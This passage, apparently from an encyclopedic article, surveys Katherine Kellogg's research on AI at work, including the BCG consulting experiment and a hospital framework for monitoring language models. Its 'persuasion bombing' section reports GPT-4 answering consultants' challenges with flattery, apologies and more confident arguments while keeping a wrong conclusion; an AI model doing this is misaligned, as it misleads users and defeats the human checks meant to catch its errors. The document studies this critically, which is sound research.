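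By 2022 Kellogg was writing about how to introduce such tools without making front-line jobs worse. Her 2021 article *Local Adaptation Without Work Intensification* is about changing people's roles around digital technology in ways that benefit both sides. The approach named in its subtitle, "experimentalist governance", comes from the study of regulation. The term generally means that a central body sets broad goals, local units try their own ways of meeting them, and everyone revises the plan based on the results. In 2022 she wrote about the subject for managers in *AI on the Front Lines*, an *MIT Sloan Management Review* article with Mark Sendak and Suresh Balu. The same year she, Sara Singer and two others published a framework for developing machine-learning tools for clinicians in repeated rounds with the people who will use them.

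River shows why the division of work matters. One of its programs, which Kellogg calls PopulationCare, listed every diabetic patient who was overdue for tests, including those with no appointment. Patients stood to gain, as did the managers, who had targets to meet, but the work fell to the assistants. They had to go through the lists, review them with the doctors and telephone the patients, but could not order tests themselves. One complained that the doctor would say "Whatever" when she brought over a list she had prepared.

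River's managers left the software as it was and instead suggested that assistants ask doctors for help with their lists as a favor, without mentioning policy. They also put up a tracking sheet showing that a doctor would have to discuss the list only once every two weeks. Doctors who had resented instructions from managers were willing to help an assistant they relied on. The share of assistants who regularly used the lists with a doctor rose from zero to 86 percent.

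Favors like these can make a tool popular without anyone settling whether its guidelines are right. One doctor agreed to check certain patients' cholesterol every year because those patients would otherwise stay on the assistant's list. Doctors said they would do this only where it didn't conflict with their clinical judgment, but clearing a colleague's list isn't a medical reason to order a blood test.

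The assistants said their working lives had improved, but Kellogg warned that managers could exploit people in their position, who have to press more powerful colleagues on someone else's behalf. Managers can reduce that risk by giving staff something they want in return, as River did when it stopped moving assistants around. Kellogg and colleagues also cite research in which firms did better with new technology when they gave workers a say in how it was introduced and trained them to fit it into their work. Firms can also pay for the extra work directly, as the online work platform LeadGenius did when it paid team leaders and junior managers for the time they spent answering other workers' questions.

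## Studies of generative AI at work, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 Kellogg has studied how consultants, doctors and lawyers cope as checking generative AI's output becomes a larger part of their jobs. Unlike River's software, which flagged patients and left the rest to the staff, generative AI can produce a whole recommendation, with reasons, in seconds. Her most frequent co-authors on the subject are Hila Lifshitz and Steven Randazzo of Warwick Business School and Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and Karim Lakhani of Harvard.

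### The jagged frontier experiment

Kellogg's studies of generative AI began with an experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues released the results as a working paper in September 2023, and *Organization Science* published them in March 2026 as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. Kellogg, the fifth of nine authors, led the qualitative part of the project with Lifshitz. Three of the authors had BCG email addresses in 2023, and the firm collected the data and gave it to the researchers.

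The experiment involved 758 early-career consultants. Each did a task without AI to set a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4 (OpenAI's best model at the time), or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts for it. The consultants had good reason to try hard, because the firm told supervisors who the top fifth were, and the bottom 5 percent lost a credit that counted toward their bonuses.

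Of the consultants, 385 developed a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 tasks, such as listing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 did this kind of work well from simple prompts. The other 373 had to tell a fictional chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet in the case looked complete, but notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer.

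| Measure | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average quality (1 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: coherence of the argument (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Brand case: average time | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |

People often quote a 40 percent gain in quality from this experiment, a figure that probably comes from the 2023 working paper. The published averages imply smaller gains of 30 percent (from 4.38 to 5.68) and 34 percent (from 4.38 to 5.86) for the two AI groups, or about 32 percent for both together. MBA students gave the main scores. The gain was 17 to 19 percent when GPT-4 did the grading and 36 to 39 percent when specialists in footwear design did.

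On the brand case, about 65 percent of the 244 consultants who had GPT-4 chose the right brand, 19 percentage points fewer than in the control group. The article's abstract describes them as "19% less likely" to be correct, but the relative drop is about 23 percent. Consultants who had received the overview did worst, perhaps because they trusted the tool more. However, the difference between the two AI groups is significant only at the 10 percent level, so it may be due to chance.

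Graders who did not know the right answer rated the AI users' recommendations as more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong, so a manager reading a wrong one would have had little warning of the error.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between the two kinds of task the jagged technological frontier. AI helps a worker on tasks inside the frontier but makes the result worse on tasks outside it that look about as difficult. The experiment shows that able people can follow AI into a mistake they would probably have avoided alone. It can't show how often this happens in ordinary consulting, because it includes only one task outside the frontier, which the researchers designed to be there.

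The finding that AI helps weaker workers most also calls for some caution. *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that consultants in the bottom half on the baseline task improved by 31 percent with AI, and those in the top half by 11 percent. Both figures compare consultants with their own baseline scores. Some in the bottom half had presumably done worse than usual on the baseline task and would have improved without AI.

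The consultants used GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, and AI models have become much more capable since. One current measure, the Remote Labor Index, gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent. A current model might well notice the clue in the interview notes. The error rates in the BCG experiment are therefore a poor guide to today's tools, although workers still have to guess which tasks a new model will get wrong.

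### Three follow-ups from the same experiment

Three later studies examine whether coaching, a different way of working or more careful checking would have helped the consultants. All three draw on the same experiment with GPT-4 at the same firm, so they cannot confirm one another as independent studies could.

Firms often expect junior staff to teach their seniors about new technology. *Novice Risk Work*, an article in *Information and Organization* (2025) with Kellogg as first author, warns against relying on this for generative AI. She and her colleagues interviewed 78 junior consultants in the summer of 2023, soon after they had used GPT-4 in the experiment. When asked how to manage the risks, the juniors mostly suggested changing people's routines on a single project. They paid less attention to the design of the system or to how the firm deployed it, and some of their advice reflected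 a poor understanding of what GPT-4 could do. The researchers did not observe juniors teaching seniors, so their warning is a prediction. At the time of the interviews, GPT-4 had been out for only a few months, and seniors had few better teachers.

*Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators*, which Kellogg's MIT publications page lists as a working paper from December 2025, sorts consultants by how they used GPT-4. Randazzo is the first author. The sample was more than 200 people who all did the same strategic task, probably the 244 who had AI for the brand case. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI* describes the groups:

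- Cyborgs, 60 percent of the sample, worked with GPT-4 from start to finish. They broke the problem into steps, added data, questioned the answers and asked for new ones.
- Centaurs, 14 percent, did the analysis themselves and used GPT-4 for particular jobs. One asked it how to calculate a market's growth rate, then worked out the figure in Excel.
- Self-automators, 27 percent, pasted everything into one or two prompts. Of these, 44 percent handed in the result unchanged, and the rest made only superficial edits.

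Centaurs gave the most accurate recommendations. Centaurs and cyborgs both produced more persuasive work than self-automators (Fortune, 2026). However, cyborgs who asked GPT-4 to check its own work sometimes accepted confident arguments for a wrong answer.

The institute recommends working like a centaur when mistakes would have serious consequences, but the evidence for this is suggestive at best. The consultants chose their own way of working, and those who insisted on doing their own analysis may have been better analysts to begin with. An experiment that assigned people to each method would settle the question.

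The study also claims that centaurs strengthened their professional skills, cyborgs learned new skills with AI, and self-automators did neither. If the task was the brand case, people with GPT-4 spent about half an hour on it, which is too short to show much about lasting expertise. The concern about self-automators is still reasonable, because someone who never does an analysis gets no practice at it. Kellogg told MIT Sloan that leaders should arrange work and training so that employees, especially novices, keep building their skills while using generative AI.

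### Persuasion bombing

The third follow-up, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, is an October 2025 working paper by Randazzo, Kellogg and four others about the cyborgs' problem. Companies often rely on a "human in the loop" to check what the AI produces, and the easiest way to check a chatbot's answer is to question the chatbot. The researchers studied what happened when BCG consultants did this with GPT-4, reading the conversation logs and classifying the tactics in its replies.

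The term "persuasion bombing" describes a model answering a user's checks with more arguments and more confidence instead of correcting its error. Walsh describes three stages in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*. When a consultant first questioned a conclusion, the model gave more statistics to support it. If the consultant persisted, the model apologized, flattered the consultant and promised transparency, but kept the same conclusion. It met further questions with a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and feeling. In one reply, GPT-4 apologized for the "confusion" and then suggested that the consultant had not provided any financial data.

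Some of this could overwhelm a reader by volume alone. *Validating LLM Output?*, MIT Sloan Management Review's summary of the article five of the researchers published there in February 2026, mentions large amounts of data and analysis that the user had not requested.

Accounts of the study give different sample sizes. Walsh reports 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants, the same number who had GPT-4 for the brand case. Most likely, 72 of the 244 tried to validate the answers. The number of prompts fits the larger group better, because 244 people would have averaged about 18 prompts each, while 72 would have averaged about 60, or about two a minute.

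Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that the researchers studied a 2023 model and that the business case may not have a correct answer. He is right about the model, but his doubt about the answer is less convincing, because 84 percent of the consultants without AI used the same spreadsheet and notes to reach the answer BCG considered correct.

A bigger difficulty is that the researchers studied GPT-4 on a case they had chosen because the model would get it wrong. When a model is right, users would want it to answer a challenge with more evidence. Finding out whether persuasion bombing makes checking useless would require comparing the model's replies when its first answer was right with its replies when it was wrong. If the replies look alike, a user learns nothing by asking. Lifshitz goes well beyond the evidence when she tells Walsh that "the entire human-in-the-loop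 architecture is compromised." The study covers people who questioned a chatbot, and many human checks do not involve questioning one.

The practical advice in Walsh's article is more convincing. It recommends that employees learn to recognize the tactics, check facts outside the chat and ask for neutral answers. Firms can also run "judge agents", separate models that criticize the first model's output. The consultants who got the brand case right without AI had the notes in front of them, and going back to those notes would have exposed the error however persuasive GPT-4's output was. Judge agents are less certain to help, because a second model may miss the same clue.

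### Why shared tools add work for experts

Kellogg had studied BCG consultants each working alone on an invented case. In her next project, she followed people building AI tools for a whole organization. She worked with Batia Wiesenfeld of New York University and Arvind Karunakaran, on whose dissertation committee she had served. For two years they studied an academic medical center and a corporate law firm, which they call NE Health and LegalCo. Doctors and other specialists at NE Health helped develop a tool that writes discharge summaries patients can understand. LegalCo's experts helped develop one for legal research.

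Both projects were supposed to free experts for more valuable work. Wiesenfeld, Karunakaran and Kellogg report in *AI Experiments Need Domain Experts. Here's How to Support Them* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2026) that the experts first had to take on more work, on top of already demanding jobs. According to MIT Sloan, the experts worked by trial and error, reviewed and refined the output with colleagues in other departments, and kept adapting the tools as the underlying models changed.

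A tool for many people takes more of this work than a tool for one person. A doctor who uses a chatbot to tidy her own notes can decide whether the result is good enough. A discharge summary for the whole hospital has to be accurate for a heart patient and for a child with a broken arm, and no single specialist can judge both. Staff have to agree on what the summary may leave out. When a new model replaces the old one, some of those judgments need checking again, so the work may continue after the tool is finished.

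Evidence from two organizations cannot show that AI always increases workloads. NE Health and LegalCo had also both chosen ambitious uses of AI, and a firm that only gives its staff a writing assistant may not see a similar effect. The headline figure in Fortune's article on the research, that 61 percent of workers now do more than one role, comes from a survey by the consulting firm Korn Ferry and does not describe either organization.

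Leaders can at least recognize checking AI as part of an expert's job. Kellogg's more recent advice, discussed below, is to reward experts for the time they spend on it. Rewards alone would not shorten their long week, so managers would also need to reduce their other work.

### Monitoring language models in hospitals

*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) proposes a way for hospitals to keep checking AI tools after they go into use. Older medical AI usually did one job, such as predicting sepsis, and became less accurate as patients came to differ from those in its training data, so hospitals monitored each model separately. A large language model can do dozens of jobs, and monitoring each job separately takes a lot of effort and can miss faults that several jobs share.

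Kellogg and colleagues suggest monitoring by capability, meaning a general function such as summarizing, translating or extracting facts. They imagine a hospital that uses one language model to summarize hospital stays, draft notes from clinic visits and write discharge instructions. Staff occasionally report missing information in each type of document, but too rarely to reveal a pattern. Because all three tasks involve summarizing, the hospital can pool the reports and see that the errors occur when the input exceeds a certain length. Shortening the input then fixes the problem in all three.

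The example is hypothetical, and the article proposes a framework without testing it. The logic is sound where jobs fail for the same reason. Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that one fix may not suit every task, and that the riskiest uses, such as recommending treatment without a human check, still need separate monitoring. For all other uses, they propose having other models screen the output often and cheaply, with people reviewing what those models flag. People would also have to check the screening models from time to time.

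One suggested measure is how often staff accept the model's output unchanged. The persuasion study is a reason for caution here, because a high acceptance rate could mean that the output is good or that it is convincing. The framework also includes expert review of accuracy, which can tell the two apart, but that again takes experts' time.

The article is also written for policymakers. Kellogg's other listed publications on AI are about its use inside organizations, and she does not appear to take a position on AI legislation or large-scale risks in any of them.

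### Advice on AI agents

In an October 2026 article for MIT Sloan, Kellogg and Rama Ramakrishnan argue that managers have spent too long debating which tasks to automate and which people should do with AI's help. AI agents can now carry out much of a workflow on their own while people supervise them. They want firms to redesign whole workflows around agents and to devote the productivity gains to new products, services, markets and jobs, not only to cutting costs.

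They recommend starting with a few valuable workflows, since each takes a large investment. They say a firm should consider how much the workflow matters to its strategy, whether the technology suits it, whether the organization is ready, what return to expect, whether the result could be reused or lead to growth, and what the risks are to compliance and equity.

The cases of NE Health and LegalCo support the advice to choose only a few workflows, because every shared tool takes time from the same experts. They also make the promised growth less certain. If an agent saves a hospital's staff 100 hours a month but specialists spend 60 hours testing and correcting it, the hospital gains at most 40 hours, and the 60 hours come from the people who are hardest to replace. A manager who counts only the savings will plan for more growth than the staff have time to deliver.

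According to MIT Sloan's *What effective AI leaders already know*, from November 2026, Kellogg and Ramakrishnan have been telling executives that agents take little time to build but far longer to validate, and that firms need experts to validate them and should reward those experts for the work. Kellogg has also developed a five-phase framework for introducing agents, which covers both the human and technical sides of the work.

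Kellogg's evidence on AI agents, unlike her evidence on hospitals, comes from case studies she developed with leaders at large firms in technology, banking and other industries for her new course on the subject. Leaders know a project's purpose and cost, but they often can't easily see who stays late to make it work. At Harbor, for example, the meeting sheets hid what the staff were really doing.
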